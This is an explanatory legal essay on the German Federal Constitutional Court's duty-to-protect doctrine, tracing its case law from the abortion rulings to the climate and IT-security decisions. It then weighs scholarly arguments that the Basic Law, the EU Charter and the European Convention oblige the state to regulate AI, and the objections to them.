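# Germany's constitutional duty to protect as a basis for AI regulation

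## What the duty to protect is and how the court developed it

The duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*) is a doctrine of German constitutional law that obliges the state to protect people's fundamental rights against threats that do not come from the state, above all those from other private parties. The Federal Constitutional Court, which reviews German statutes and can declare them void, developed the doctrine from 1975 onwards by interpreting the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949. The leading cases concerned abortion, a kidnapping, nuclear power, stored nerve gas, climate change and the rationing of intensive care. None concerned AI, so legal scholars who argue that the Basic Law obliges the German state to regulate AI are extending the doctrine beyond the dangers for which the court developed it.

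### Defensive rights and the duty to protect

Fundamental rights are primarily defensive rights, which bar the state from interfering with people. Suppose that fumes from a chemical plant make a resident of a neighbouring village ill. If the state owns the plant, the resident can invoke the right to physical integrity as a defensive right and demand that the state stop. If a private company owns the plant, the state has not caused the harm, but the resident still has a constitutional claim that the state should act, for instance by setting emission limits, sending inspectors or closing the plant. The company is a third party with defensive rights of its own, to its property and its trade, and the state restricts those rights when it protects the resident.

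Courts find a claim to protection harder to enforce than a claim to be left alone. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in *Climate Change* (2021) that this is because defensive rights prohibit certain forms of state conduct, whereas duties to protect are "essentially unspecified". Many rules might keep the villagers healthy, and the constitution does not specify which to adopt. Parliament therefore has legislative discretion to assess the danger and choose how to meet it. Much of the case law is about how far the court may review that choice.

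The Basic Law contains no general clause on protection against private parties, so the court relies on two provisions. Article 1(1) declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to "respect and protect" it. The state must therefore act to protect dignity as well as refrain from violating it. Article 2(2) gives every person the right to life and physical integrity but does not mention protection.

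The court has combined the two provisions in different ways. In its *Judgment of 25 February 1975*, the Federal Constitutional Court derived the duty to protect life directly from Article 2(2) and cited Article 1(1) as further support. In its second abortion ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court (1993) based the duty on Article 1(1) and used Article 2(2) to define what the state must protect and how far. By 2021 it was also deriving duties to protect from other rights, including the right to property.

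A right worded as a liberty does not obviously oblige the state to act against private persons. The court based that obligation on an idea from its 1958 Lüth ruling. The ruling held that fundamental rights are claims individuals hold against the state, and that they also form an objective system of values that guides legislation, administration and the courts in every area of law. If human life is such a value, a parliament that leaves private persons free to destroy it can breach the constitution even if no official has harmed anyone.

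### The first abortion ruling and the Schleyer case

In June 1974 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, removed criminal punishment for abortions that a physician performed with the woman's consent in the first twelve weeks after conception. Supporters of the reform argued that the threat of punishment had never prevented abortions and that compulsory counselling would protect unborn life better. Five state governments and 193 members of the Bundestag asked the court to review the law.

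The Federal Constitutional Court declared the central provision void, with two judges dissenting. It left open whether a foetus itself holds fundamental rights, because the objective value of life was enough to bind the state. It held that the duty to protect is "comprehensive", meaning that the state must refrain from attacking unborn life and must also shield it from unlawful interference by others, including the pregnant woman. The duty grows with the rank of the interest at stake, and life ranks highest.

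The court left the choice of means primarily to parliament, which could prefer counselling and social support to punishment if its measures together gave protection matching the importance of life. If nothing else could achieve this, parliament had to use the criminal law. The court rejected the objection that a right to freedom can never produce a duty to punish. It reasoned that protecting one person often means restricting another, and that parliament must balance the two under the principle of proportionality. It found that the 1974 law failed to mark abortion as wrong outside exceptional cases such as a danger to the woman's life or severe hardship.

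The ruling established that private acts can trigger the duty and that parliament can breach it by withdrawing protection. It also showed how intrusive the duty can be, because the court required parliament to keep a criminal prohibition that an elected majority had voted to relax. The court also wrote interim rules until a new law was in place.

Two years later the court refused to prescribe how the state should protect a life. On 5 September 1977 terrorists abducted Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the West German employers' association, and murdered the men escorting him. They threatened to kill Schleyer unless the authorities released eleven named prisoners and let them leave the country. His son, acting for him, asked for an injunction ordering the federal government and four state governments to meet the demands. The court heard the case on 15 October and ruled the next day.

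In *The limits of constitutional review in cases of terrorist ransom demands* (1977), the Federal Constitutional Court repeated that the duty to protect life is comprehensive and that all state organs must take it particularly seriously. It nevertheless rejected the application, because state organs generally decide for themselves which measures are suitable and necessary. They can be required to take a specific measure if life cannot be effectively protected in any other way, but the court held that this was not such a case.

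The court had to justify that conclusion because the application described the prisoners' release as the only way to save Schleyer. It reasoned that the state must protect all citizens as a group as well as each individual. It said that if constitutional law fixed the response to a kidnapping in advance, terrorists could predict it, and the state could no longer protect anyone. The kidnappers killed Schleyer within days. His case shows that a person in acute and undisputed danger may have a right to protection but no right to the only measure that would help him.

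### The chemical weapons decision and the evident-inadequacy test

In rulings of 1978 and 1979 on nuclear power, the court extended the duty from deliberate attacks to technical risks. The next major case concerned what an individual has to prove when they consider the state's existing precautions too weak.

The complainants lived or worked between two and 33 kilometres from places where they believed the United States was storing chemical weapons. They assumed a stock of at least 1,000 tons of nerve gas and feared accidents, faulty handling and sabotage. The German government confirmed that American forces kept a limited quantity of such weapons in the country, but did not say where because the United States had not authorised it to. The complainants wanted the weapons removed, or at least better safety measures and a chance to be heard. They filed constitutional complaints, in which a person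 asks the court to find a violation of their own fundamental rights.

In *Chemical Weapons Storage* (1987), the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that individuals can invoke the duty to protect life and health, because a breach of that duty also violates their right under Article 2(2). But the court made a breach hard to establish. Parliament and government have broad discretion to assess a danger, evaluate it and decide how to act, and they may take competing public and private interests into account. The court reviews those choices only to a limited extent. How closely it does so depends on the subject, how certain a judgment it can reach and the importance of the interests at stake.

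The evident-inadequacy test follows from this. A complainant must show conclusively either that the authorities took no protective measures or that their measures are manifestly "entirely unsuitable or completely inadequate" for the purpose. A complainant who demands one specific measure must also show that no other measure would satisfy the duty.

The complainants fell far short of this standard. They had not argued that the hazards of storage were uncontrollable or responded in detail to the government's account of the existing precautions, and they could not name an incident that had harmed or endangered the population. They objected that German disaster-control authorities did not know where the weapons were, but the court thought that American forces could deal with the source of an accident, warn the public and organise evacuations, if necessary together with German authorities working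 from general disaster plans.

The court dismissed the complaints against the government as inadmissible, but it examined parliament's consent to the treaties under which the weapons were in Germany and found no violation. The foreign forces had to observe German safety law as a minimum standard, and national defence could justify a higher risk than civilian installations may impose.

The test clearly favors the state in this case, because the complainants had to show that precautions had failed around a site whose location was secret. The court noted that they had not claimed the secrecy prevented them from making their case, but it did not say what would have followed if they had.

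### The second abortion ruling and the prohibition of insufficient protection

After reunification Germany needed a single abortion law, and in July 1992 the Bundestag adopted one. An abortion by a physician in the first twelve weeks was to be "not illegal" if the woman had first received counselling. Bavaria and 249 members of the Bundestag challenged the law.

In its judgment of 28 May 1993, the Federal Constitutional Court applied a stricter standard, the prohibition of insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*), a term it took from legal scholarship. Parliament still decides the nature and extent of protection, but its measures must be sufficient to provide protection that is effective and, taking conflicting interests into account, appropriate. They must also rest on "a careful analysis of facts and tenable assessments". Under this standard, the court can examine how parliament arrived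 at its law as well as the law itself.

Applying it, the court declared void the provision that made abortion lawful after counselling and the provision on counselling itself. It accepted that parliament could rely on counselling instead of the threat of punishment in early pregnancy, even though experts disagreed about whether this would protect unborn life better. But the law had to keep abortion prohibited in principle throughout pregnancy, and counselling had to encourage the woman to continue. Parliament also had to monitor the law's effects and improve it if it fell short. As a result, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Liberal Abortion Law Overturned by German Court*, most abortions were technically illegal but not punishable.

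The two standards compare as follows.

| | Evident-inadequacy test | Prohibition of insufficient protection |
|---|---|---|
| Leading decision | Chemical weapons, 1987 | Second abortion ruling, 1993 |
| The state breaches its duty if | it does nothing, or its measures are plainly unsuitable or wholly inadequate | its measures do not provide appropriate and effective protection, or lack a careful factual basis |
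| Who brought the case | Individuals living or working near suspected storage sites | Bavaria and 249 members of the Bundestag |
| Result | No breach | Key provisions void |

The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose parliament responds to the fumes from the chemical plant with a law that requires the company to measure its own emissions once a year and sets the limit using old health data. Under the evident-inadequacy test, the resident will probably lose, because a measure exists and annual measurement has some use. Under the prohibition of insufficient protection, the resident can argue that nobody checks the company's figures and that parliament overlooked newer studies, and the court would have to examine both points.

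The court's more recent formula lies between the two. In *Climate Change*, the Federal Constitutional Court said it will find a breach if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they "fall significantly short of the protection goal". The last alternative goes beyond the 1987 wording by letting the court compare the level of protection with the goal, but the formula does not repeat the 1993 requirement of careful fact-finding. How strict the formula is in practice depends on what the court counts as a significant shortfall.

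### The climate decision of 2021

In the climate case, the court applied this formula to a danger that is global, gradual and partly uncertain. The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and set annual emission amounts up to that year. People living in Germany, some of them minors, and fifteen people from Bangladesh and Nepal complained that this was too little.

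The Federal Constitutional Court held that the duty to protect life and health includes protection against the risks of climate change, whoever causes them. Germany had to take its own measures and work for an international solution, even though it cannot stop global warming alone. The duty can also extend to future generations, but only as an objective obligation of the state. Future generations do not yet hold fundamental rights, so they have no individual claim to enforce.

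The court found no breach of this duty. The Act would have been manifestly unsuitable if it had cut emissions without aiming for climate neutrality, and completely inadequate if it had relied on adaptation alone, such as flood defences and cooler cities, but it did neither. It was harder to decide whether the Act fell significantly short. The complainants wanted a limit of 1.5°C, while the Act adopted the Paris Agreement's target of well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C. Given the scientific uncertainty, the court left that choice to parliament.

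The court also found that the path towards the target did not breach the duty to protect. The judges acknowledged that the reductions planned up to 2030 were possibly still geared to 2°C of warming, and two studies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only about 51 or 52 percent instead of 55. But adaptation could still reduce the danger to health, and the government still had time to correct the shortfall. The court left open whether Germany owed protection to the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal, because Germany would not have violated such a duty either.

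The Act partly failed on a different ground. Article 20a of the Basic Law, which protects the natural foundations of life, obliges the state to take climate action. This duty and the temperature target that parliament had chosen limit how much carbon dioxide Germany may still emit. Emissions that the Act allows before 2030 permanently use up part of that amount. The less remains, the more severely the state will later have to restrict the many private and economic activities that cause emissions.

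The court therefore treated the generous allowances before 2030 as already affecting people's freedom after 2030. It called this an "advance interference-like effect" and required the state to justify it. Parliament had to spread the burden proportionately over time, but the Act's rules on reductions from 2031 onwards were not detailed enough. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to add the missing rules.

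This part of the reasoning is closer to a defensive right than to the duty to protect. The complainants in Germany won because of restrictions the state would later have to impose on them, not because it had protected their lives and health too weakly. The decision is good authority for the claim that the duty covers diffuse, long-term dangers with many causes abroad, but it does little to show that the court will enforce the duty strictly against them.

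### The triage decision and its aftermath

Nine months later the court did find a breach. During the COVID-19 pandemic, no statute governed who should receive intensive care if hospitals ran out of capacity. Doctors widely relied on recommendations from medical associations, which made the chance of successful treatment the deciding factor. The complainants feared that doctors would count their disabilities as additional illnesses or signs of frailty and give them lower priority. They challenged parliament's failure to legislate.

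In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the complaint of eight of the nine complainants. It based the duty to protect on Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, which prohibits disadvantaging anyone because of disability. This provision gives the state a general mandate to protect people with disabilities, including against third parties. The mandate can become a specific duty to act when they are particularly vulnerable, for example when discrimination endangers an interest as important as life.

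The complainants only had to show a real risk, not just a theoretical one, that a doctor would pass them over. They did not have to show that this had already happened or was certain to happen. In July 2020 the court refused them an injunction because it saw no specific risk at that time that intensive care would run short. When it decided the case in December 2021, it considered the risk real.

The complaint succeeded even under a lenient standard because parliament had taken no measures against this particular danger. The case is therefore only limited evidence of how the court would judge a law that exists but may be too weak. The court ordered parliament to act as soon as possible but let it design the rules, provided that they gave people with disabilities sufficient protection in practice.

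Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the federal Infection Protection Act to regulate the allocation of scarce intensive care. On 23 September 2025, the court declared section 5c void because it was incompatible with the freedom of occupation in Article 12(1), according to the operative part of its order, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). The Library of Congress reports in *Germany* (2025) that the provision was incompatible with the occupational freedom of health care workers.

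In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen) explained that the federal parliament had no power to make the triage rule and that the court had not examined the rule's content. They called on the states to agree promptly on uniform rules, because the nationwide protection that parliament had introduced after the 2021 decision no longer existed.

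## The argument that the state must regulate AI

Parliament regulates many dangers by choice, but scholars who apply the duty to protect to AI argue that the constitution obliges parliament to act. Their argument has four steps.

1. The Basic Law protects a particular interest, such as life, health, equal treatment or the free development of the personality, and the state must protect that interest against private parties.
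2. A private developer or user of AI endangers it.
3. Existing law does not protect people well enough.
4. The legislature must therefore pass rules that do.

Step 1 is a legal claim, which the Federal Constitutional Court settled long ago for life and health. Step 2 is a factual claim, and often a forecast. Step 3 combines two legal questions (what the statutes require and how much protection is enough) with a factual one (whether companies obey the statutes). Step 4 is a legal conclusion from the other three, but it normally entitles people only to adequate rules, not to a particular rule such as a ban on a type of AI system.

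### The decision on IT security flaws

The nearest precedent is the Federal Constitutional Court's order of 8 June 2021, *IT security vulnerabilities*. A police law in the state of Baden-Württemberg allowed officers to intercept messages by secretly installing surveillance software on a device. One way to do this is through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw in hardware or software that its developer does not know about. The complainants argued that the law gave the authorities a reason to keep such flaws secret, and that criminals could then use them against anyone. They wanted the state to regulate how authorities handle the flaws they learn of.

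On step 1, the court agreed with them. It held that two rights oblige the state to protect users of IT systems against private attackers: the privacy of telecommunications in Article 10(1), and the right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, which the court derives from Articles 2(1) and 1(1). It reasoned that people increasingly need IT systems to exercise their freedoms and can hardly avoid the risks by not using them. Supporters of AI regulation can make the same point about a bank's scoring system, which a loan applicant cannot opt out of.

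The court also explained why the state's general mandate to protect users had become a specific duty in this case. The authorities knew about the flaws, which could cause major damage, including blackmail and the disruption of industry. Users could not protect themselves against flaws that even the developer had not found.

The resulting duty was mainly procedural. The law had to require an authority that learns of a zero-day vulnerability to weigh the flaw's value for surveillance against the risk that others will discover it. The authority must report the flaw to the developer unless the interest in keeping it open outweighs the risk. The complainants had no right to a complete ban on using such flaws, or to have every flaw reported immediately.

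The first two conditions, major damage and people's inability to protect themselves, can easily apply to AI, but the third is harder to meet. The court said the special obligation arose specifically because the state knew something the developers did not, whereas an AI company usually knows more about its model than any authority. The precedent therefore fits best where a public body tests a model and finds a dangerous flaw that the developer has missed. In other cases, supporters need a different reason for a specific duty, such as people's particular vulnerability, which the court relied on in its triage decision.

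The court still dismissed the complaint as inadmissible, mainly because of step 3. Someone who claims that the legislature has breached its duty to protect must outline the relevant legislation as a whole and explain why it falls short. Picking out individual gaps is not enough. The complainants had not dealt adequately with the rules on data protection impact assessments, the state's new Cybersecurity Act, a reporting standard for public bodies, or a clause in the police law that required officers to protect their methods against unauthorised use. The court expected them to address the Cybersecurity Act properly even though it entered into force only after they had filed their complaint.

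The court also held that the complainants should have gone to the administrative courts first. Much of the relevant law was new, and nobody had yet established whether it already required the authorities to weigh the risks.

In the climate case, the complainants did not have to identify every relevant measure, because parliament had passed one broad framework that they could challenge as a whole. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to make the same exception for IT security. AI complainants would face a similar problem, since data protection law, equality law, media law and the AI Act can all apply to the same system. Anyone who complains that the legislature has failed to regulate AI would have to go through these rules and show that they leave people unprotected even on a favourable reading. They would not have to show that they are more affected than others, since the court accepted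 that using IT systems was enough.

### Minors and generative AI

The media lawyer Jörg Ukrow (2023) explicitly links the duty to protect to AI in *Kinder- und Jugendmedienschutz und Künstliche Intelligenz*, a legal opinion for the Kommission für Jugendmedienschutz, the German regulator that protects minors in the media. In his view, the duty can cover dangers that come from neither a person nor nature, including those caused by AI. He also holds that the duty develops along with technology and extends to AI risks that could stop minors from growing into responsible and sociable adults.

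Step 1 is harder here because the Basic Law's fundamental rights do not expressly oblige the state to protect young people. Article 5(2) mentions the protection of young people only as a reason for restricting freedom of expression and the media. Ukrow nevertheless considers this protection an interest of constitutional rank. He also relies on Article 24(1) of the EU Charter, which entitles children to the protection and care necessary for their well-being, and sees no reason why this entitlement should not cover dangers posed by the media.

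For step 2, he lists material that people can produce quickly with generative AI, such as disinformation, incitement to hatred, pornography and depictions that glorify violence. He describes these problems as already visible. He adds that chatbots make grooming and bullying easier, and that minors who see harmful content every day may become numb to it. He also predicts that the volume and quality of AI-generated disinformation will exceed what moderators and regulators can detect, and he thinks this may undermine minors' trust in democratic processes.

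For step 3, he identifies gaps in several areas of law. Media law has not given enough weight to the role of intermediaries, which pass on other people's content, in protecting minors. Rules against age discrimination mostly bind the state and offer too little protection between private parties. He expected the AI Act, then still a proposal, to leave this gap open.

At step 4 he is more cautious. He asks whether the law on protecting minors in the media should also bind AI developers, a question he says arises at least as a matter of policy, "if not also" for constitutional reasons. He is firmer in demanding that legislatures keep checking whether their rules still work and amend them more often than before. He also suggests supervised self-regulation, which German youth media law already uses, and training generative AI on data that reflect German standards for protecting minors.

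The case for applying the duty is strong, but the case that the state has breached it is weaker. Germany already has a treaty between its states on protecting minors in the media. A court applying the evident-inadequacy test would probably treat this treaty as a protective measure with some effect, even if it does not mention AI developers. Ukrow's call for regular review would carry more weight under the prohibition of insufficient protection, which requires parliament to base its rules on careful fact-finding.

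### Discrimination by algorithms

When a scoring system rejects a loan application, the applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved, whereas minors can at least see a harmful image or message. *The General Equal Treatment Act and protection against discrimination* (Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, 2023), a legal opinion for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, examines this problem.

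They describe systems that combine two algorithms. One finds patterns in data about past behaviour and turns them into rules, and the other applies these rules to an individual, for instance to predict whether they will repay a loan. Such a system can discriminate without using a protected characteristic. If many migrants live in one district, a postcode can stand in for origin. Uninterrupted employment can stand in for sex, because women interrupt their careers more often for pregnancy and maternity leave.

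Article 3(1) of the Basic Law requires equal treatment, and Article 3(3) prohibits disadvantaging anyone because of characteristics such as sex, origin, faith or disability. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh argue that this protection also covers indirect discrimination and discrimination through proxies such as postcodes. But Article 3 does not directly bind a private bank or employer. Fundamental rights influence how courts interpret private law, but lawyers disagree about whether Article 3(3) can bind private persons in this way.

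The Federal Constitutional Court has gone further in special cases. In its decision on stadium bans, it held that an organiser who opens an event to a large audience may not exclude people without an objective reason if attendance matters considerably for participation in social life. It mentioned monopolies and structural superiority as other possible grounds for such a responsibility. Spiecker and Towfigh do not infer from this that private parties have a general duty to treat people equally. They conclude that ordinary statutes must close the gaps.

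This conclusion is close to the duty to protect, although it starts from the limited effect of Article 3 between private parties. The triage decision gives people with disabilities a more direct argument, because the court derived the duty from Article 3(3) itself. For women, Article 3(2) contains a mandate to promote equality. Someone who argues from origin or religion would have to persuade the court to extend its reasoning about disability.

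The main statute is the General Equal Treatment Act, which prohibits discrimination in employment and in many private contracts. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh find that only individuals can bring claims under it, and that they can rarely find out how a system reached its result. The agency can ask a company for a statement about its system, but the company does not have to answer. The Act binds employers, landlords and insurers but not the developers who supply them with software.

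They propose that the legislature extend the Act to developers and service providers and empower the agency to demand information, investigate, and bring cases itself. Anti-discrimination associations should be able to pursue claims on behalf of the people affected. Courts should also interpret the existing rule on the burden of proof in light of how little claimants can know about an algorithm.

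The opinion's legal case for reform draws heavily on EU law. The EU's equal treatment directives require effective and dissuasive sanctions, and the opinion concludes that the Act's weak enforcement violates EU law. Such directives are easier to enforce than the duty to protect because they specify much more precisely what the state must achieve.

### Catastrophic risks and the guarantee fund

In a 2018 book chapter, Silja Vöneky, a professor of public law in Freiburg, argued that international human rights oblige states to prevent existential and global catastrophic risks from research and technology. Human rights do not bind companies directly, but states must protect these rights and therefore have to regulate companies whose activities carry particular risks.

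Vöneky later applied this approach to AI with the financial mathematician Thorsten Schmidt. In *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* (2021), they argue that every state must protect at least those human rights that belong to customary international law, whatever its constitution or treaties provide. Their argument is therefore broader than one based on the Basic Law, but the Federal Constitutional Court's tests do not automatically apply to it.

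They treat superhuman AI as an unlikely but catastrophic scenario that states should not ignore. They also consider more ordinary risks, such as faulty medical devices and unstable trading systems. They cite the 2010 crash, when automated selling wiped almost $1 trillion off US shares for several minutes. They want states to regulate high-risk AI before damage occurs, because rules made afterwards would be too late to protect human rights.

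In their view, the usual instruments do not achieve this. If the threshold for approval is too high, it keeps useful products off the market, and if it is too low, unsafe products get through with no money set aside to compensate for the harm. Compulsory insurance may fail because insurers have too little data on new technologies. Germany's Genetic Engineering Act provided for compulsory insurance, but the government never issued the regulation needed to implement it.

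Schmidt and Vöneky therefore propose a guarantee fund, modelled on the capital that banks must hold against losses. If a company developed a driverless car, for example, an independent commission of experts would first assess whether the car is a high-risk product, using data on similar vehicles or, if it is entirely new, test cases. The experts would then describe possible accidents and other losses, estimate how likely they are, and set an amount based on these estimates and the company's finances.

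The company pays this amount into the fund before it sells the car, and the money covers any damage the car causes. The company also needs a reliable way to test the car before the car can enter the market, and must collect data on its performance afterwards. The commission reviews the risk every year and can change the amount. If the car causes no damage over a period such as five to ten years, the company gets its money back.

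The proposal suits products that cause limited and measurable damage. It is less convincing for superhuman AI, since no fund could compensate humanity for its extinction. The required payment could still discourage a company from launching a dangerous system, and the commission might discover the danger beforehand. But the company pays only after development and before market entry, so the fund would come too late if a system caused a catastrophe during testing or internal use.

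Even a state that accepts the duty Vöneky describes would not have to create this fund, because it could choose another effective measure. Schmidt and Vöneky also cite a 2016 judgment on Germany's exit from nuclear power, in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament may reassess a high-risk technology when public attitudes change, even without new facts. The judgment supports a parliament that wants to restrict AI, but it does not require parliament to do so.

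### The EU Charter and the European Convention

The EU Charter supports a similar argument about the EU itself. Ukrow holds that fundamental rights can oblige both the EU and its member states to actively protect people. He found signs of such duties in the proposal for the AI Act, especially in provisions meant to reduce algorithmic discrimination by private parties. The ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, notes that the Act largely follows the Charter's language. Article 27 of the Act, for instance, requires many organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk AI system.

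These provisions show that the EU legislature chose to protect fundamental rights, but not that the Charter required every provision. The ADAPT Centre points out that the Act also pursues free movement of AI systems within the EU, and expects that most measures to protect fundamental rights will have to be balanced against this aim. The Charter is also of limited use against Germany, because it binds member states only when they apply EU law.

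The European Convention on Human Rights also binds Germany. *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe* (2025) explains that a person cannot use the Convention to sue a company, but can complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the state failed to protect them against one. The state's duty under Article 8, which protects private life and correspondence, includes protecting the confidentiality of communications. If an AI service secretly read its users' private messages and national law offered no protection, this could therefore raise an issue under the Convention.

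The most useful case law on threats to life concerns dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) and *Kolyadenko v. Russia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with a waste-collection site and a reservoir near people's homes. The Court requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities, and to make those responsible take practical safety measures. This duty is more specific than the German formula because it specifies the kinds of rules a state needs.

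Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply this case law to the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that together these oblige states to regulate AI development, including development by private companies. They leave open what form the regulation should take.

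One obstacle is a line of cases in which the European Court of Human Rights requires a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues reply that this standard concerns the protection of particular individuals, for example by the police, whereas the duty to regulate dangerous activities applies to the public at large and does not require an imminent threat. The distinction is sound, but researchers still disagree about whether and how AI could destroy humanity, whereas engineers know how a reservoir can flood a village. The dangerous-activities cases therefore better support regulating AI in cars, hospitals or power grids, where it is much clearer how a failure could kill people.

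### The analogy with the climate decision

The climate decision suggests another argument for acting early. In that case, the court treated lax rules in the present as a burden on future freedom. Supporters of AI regulation could similarly argue that if Germany leaves AI largely unregulated now, it may have to impose much harsher restrictions later. They could base this argument on a defensive right, so they would not have to show that the state's protection was plainly inadequate.

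Some evidence supports the factual part of this argument. Ukrow warns that regulating new technology too late or too little allows private structures to become entrenched, and that these can obstruct the exercise of fundamental rights. The Federal Constitutional Court observed in the IT security case that people's dependence on information technology keeps growing. If hospitals and public offices come to rely on an unsafe AI system, shutting it down will be more disruptive than setting conditions at the start would have been.

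But the reasoning in the climate case depended on a limited emissions budget, which made later restrictions a foreseeable legal consequence of earlier emissions. AI has no comparable budget. A company that releases a chatbot does not reduce the number that others may release, and the Basic Law sets no final limit on AI that the state must meet.

The closest parallel is an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a powerful model (the numerical values that determine how it works). Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot get them back. If people then used the model for attacks, the state might have to respond with intrusive surveillance or strict limits on computing power. Yet a later parliament could instead strengthen defences or accept more risk, so the harsher restrictions would not be legally unavoidable in the way climate measures were.

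The analogy also raises the question of who could file a constitutional complaint. Climate restrictions would affect almost everyone, because nearly all activities cause emissions, but AI restrictions would mainly affect developers and users. They would have to argue that the state should restrict them now to spare them harsher restrictions later. People who fear harm from AI want protection from others, so they would usually have to rely on the duty to protect and its more lenient standard of review. For them, the danger of delay is mainly a reason why adequate protection has to start early.

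## Objections from parliament's discretion, developers' rights and EU law

Critics can accept that AI endangers fundamental rights and still argue that the constitution leaves the choice of rules to parliament, that such rules restrict developers' rights, and that EU law now governs most of the field.

### Parliament's discretion

The duty to protect requires a result, which many different laws may achieve. Martin Eifert, a professor of public law at Humboldt University in Berlin, applied this point to AI in *Staatliche Verantwortung für KI-Infrastrukturen und Datensicherheit* (2020). He describes the spread of AI as an experiment that society is carrying out on itself in real time. He writes that people worry most about AI systems making opaque decisions and pursuing their goals with unprecedented consistency. Even law enforcement can become threatening when it is this consistent, since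 nobody really wants the state to punish every case of speeding.

Eifert accepts that fundamental rights give the state a mandate to protect people during this experiment. But the constitution guarantees only that the protection will be sufficient in the end. The legislature must develop the instruments without restricting freedom disproportionately. Its discretion widens when future developments and dangers are uncertain, as they are in many areas of AI. Eifert therefore advises caution about deriving specific rules directly from the constitution and sees steering innovation as primarily a political task.

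One instrument he discusses is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product under close supervision. For example, a company that offers investment advice by algorithm explains the product and its risks to the authority, agrees on a test procedure, runs the test for a limited time and reports the results. The authority may relax its licensing rules during the test but usually keeps the rules that protect customers. Parliament could instead ban such advice or require a full licence from the start. If all three options protect customers adequately, a court cannot derive any one of them from the constitution.

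According to the Federal Constitutional Court's profile *Prof. Dr. Martin Eifert, LL.M. (Berkeley)*, Eifert has been a justice since February 2023 and sits in the First Senate, which decided the climate, IT security and triage cases. He wrote the essay as a scholar before joining the court, and he is one of eight justices in the senate, so the essay does not show how the court would decide a case on AI.

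Some scholars reject the duty to protect altogether. Christian Calliess (2021), in *Fundamental Rights Protection in Germany*, reports that they mainly fear that the constitutional court will gain too much influence at parliament's expense. Calliess, a professor of public law at the Free University of Berlin, replies that parliament has discretion so that it can fulfil the duty effectively. Its discretion therefore ends where protection falls below a minimum standard. He adds that once a statute is passed, the authorities must enforce it and the legislature must adapt it to technical and social change.

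Calliess also argues that procedure should compensate for weak judicial review. The more freedom parliament has over the content of protection, the more important it is that the people at risk can obtain information, take part in the authorities' decisions and go to court. For AI, this could mean that a developer has to disclose its safety test results, or that patients' groups can comment before a hospital introduces a diagnostic system. This answers Eifert's objection well, because a court can require such a procedure without deciding which AI systems are acceptable. The duty in the IT security case was also procedural.

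Other scholars try to avoid the lenient review by treating harm caused by private parties as the state's own interference. They argue that if a statute permits an activity, other people have to tolerate its effects, so the state is responsible for those effects. A person harmed by a lawful AI system could then invoke a defensive right against the state. Calliess accepts this argument only to a limited extent. If everything the state fails to prohibit counted as interference, nearly all private conduct would need a statutory basis, and the courts would gain even more power over parliament.

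### What the court can order

According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Die Verfassungsbeschwerde*, if a constitutional complaint succeeds, the Federal Constitutional Court overturns the challenged court decision or declares the statute void. Neither remedy helps much when the complaint is about missing protection, because there is nothing to declare void if parliament has passed no law, and voiding a weak AI law would leave people with even less protection.

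The court can instead leave a deficient law in force and set a deadline for replacing it. In *§§ 20, 21 BVerfSchG partiell verfassungswidrig* (2022), a case about how the domestic intelligence service shares personal data, the Federal Constitutional Court left the provisions in force under certain conditions and required new ones by the end of 2023. That case concerned defensive rights, but the same method would suit an AI law that protects people too weakly. If there were no law, the court could declare that parliament had breached its duty and order it to legislate, as it did in the triage case.

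These remedies partly answer the fear that judges would write Germany's AI policy, because parliament can still design the rules. But the court can restrict parliament's choices, as it did in the abortion rulings when it set out in detail what an acceptable law had to contain. It would go similarly far if it demanded a licence for powerful AI models.

### Developers' rights and the dissent of 1975

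The state can protect people from AI only by restricting those who develop or use it. Ukrow mentions developers' freedom of research and users' occupational freedom, and holds that the legislature must balance these against the rights of the people it protects. A critic can object that fundamental rights exist to limit the state, but the duty to protect would make them oblige it to impose bans, licensing requirements and fines on people who may not have harmed anyone.

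Two judges, Wiltraut Rupp-von Brünneck and Helmut Simon, raised this objection in their dissent from the first abortion ruling in 1975. Without denying that unborn life deserves protection, they objected that the court was using a fundamental right to oblige parliament to punish, which is the most severe way a state can restrict freedom. They warned that this reasoning could make fundamental rights the basis for a mass of restrictive rules in the name of securing freedom. They also thought the court was taking a decision that belonged to parliament.

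The dissent is strongest where the state threatens people with criminal punishment, so it applies less directly to AI regulation, which mostly works through product rules and supervision. Its general point still applies, because almost any technology can endanger someone's rights, and a duty to protect without limits could therefore justify almost any restriction.

Calliess replies that the state owes something to both sides. It must respect the developer's freedom and protect the people whom the developer endangers, and if it does nothing, they bear the cost. He describes a corridor within which parliament can choose. The principle of proportionality forms one edge, and a restriction that goes beyond it violates the developer's rights. The prohibition of insufficient protection forms the other. To find that edge, Calliess first asks whether the state has any concept for protecting the interest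 at all. If it does, he asks three further questions:

1. Can the concept protect the interest effectively?
2. Is there a more effective concept that does not burden third parties or public interests more heavily?
3. Is it reasonable to expect the people at risk to accept the danger that remains, given the conflicting interests?

### A licence for powerful AI models

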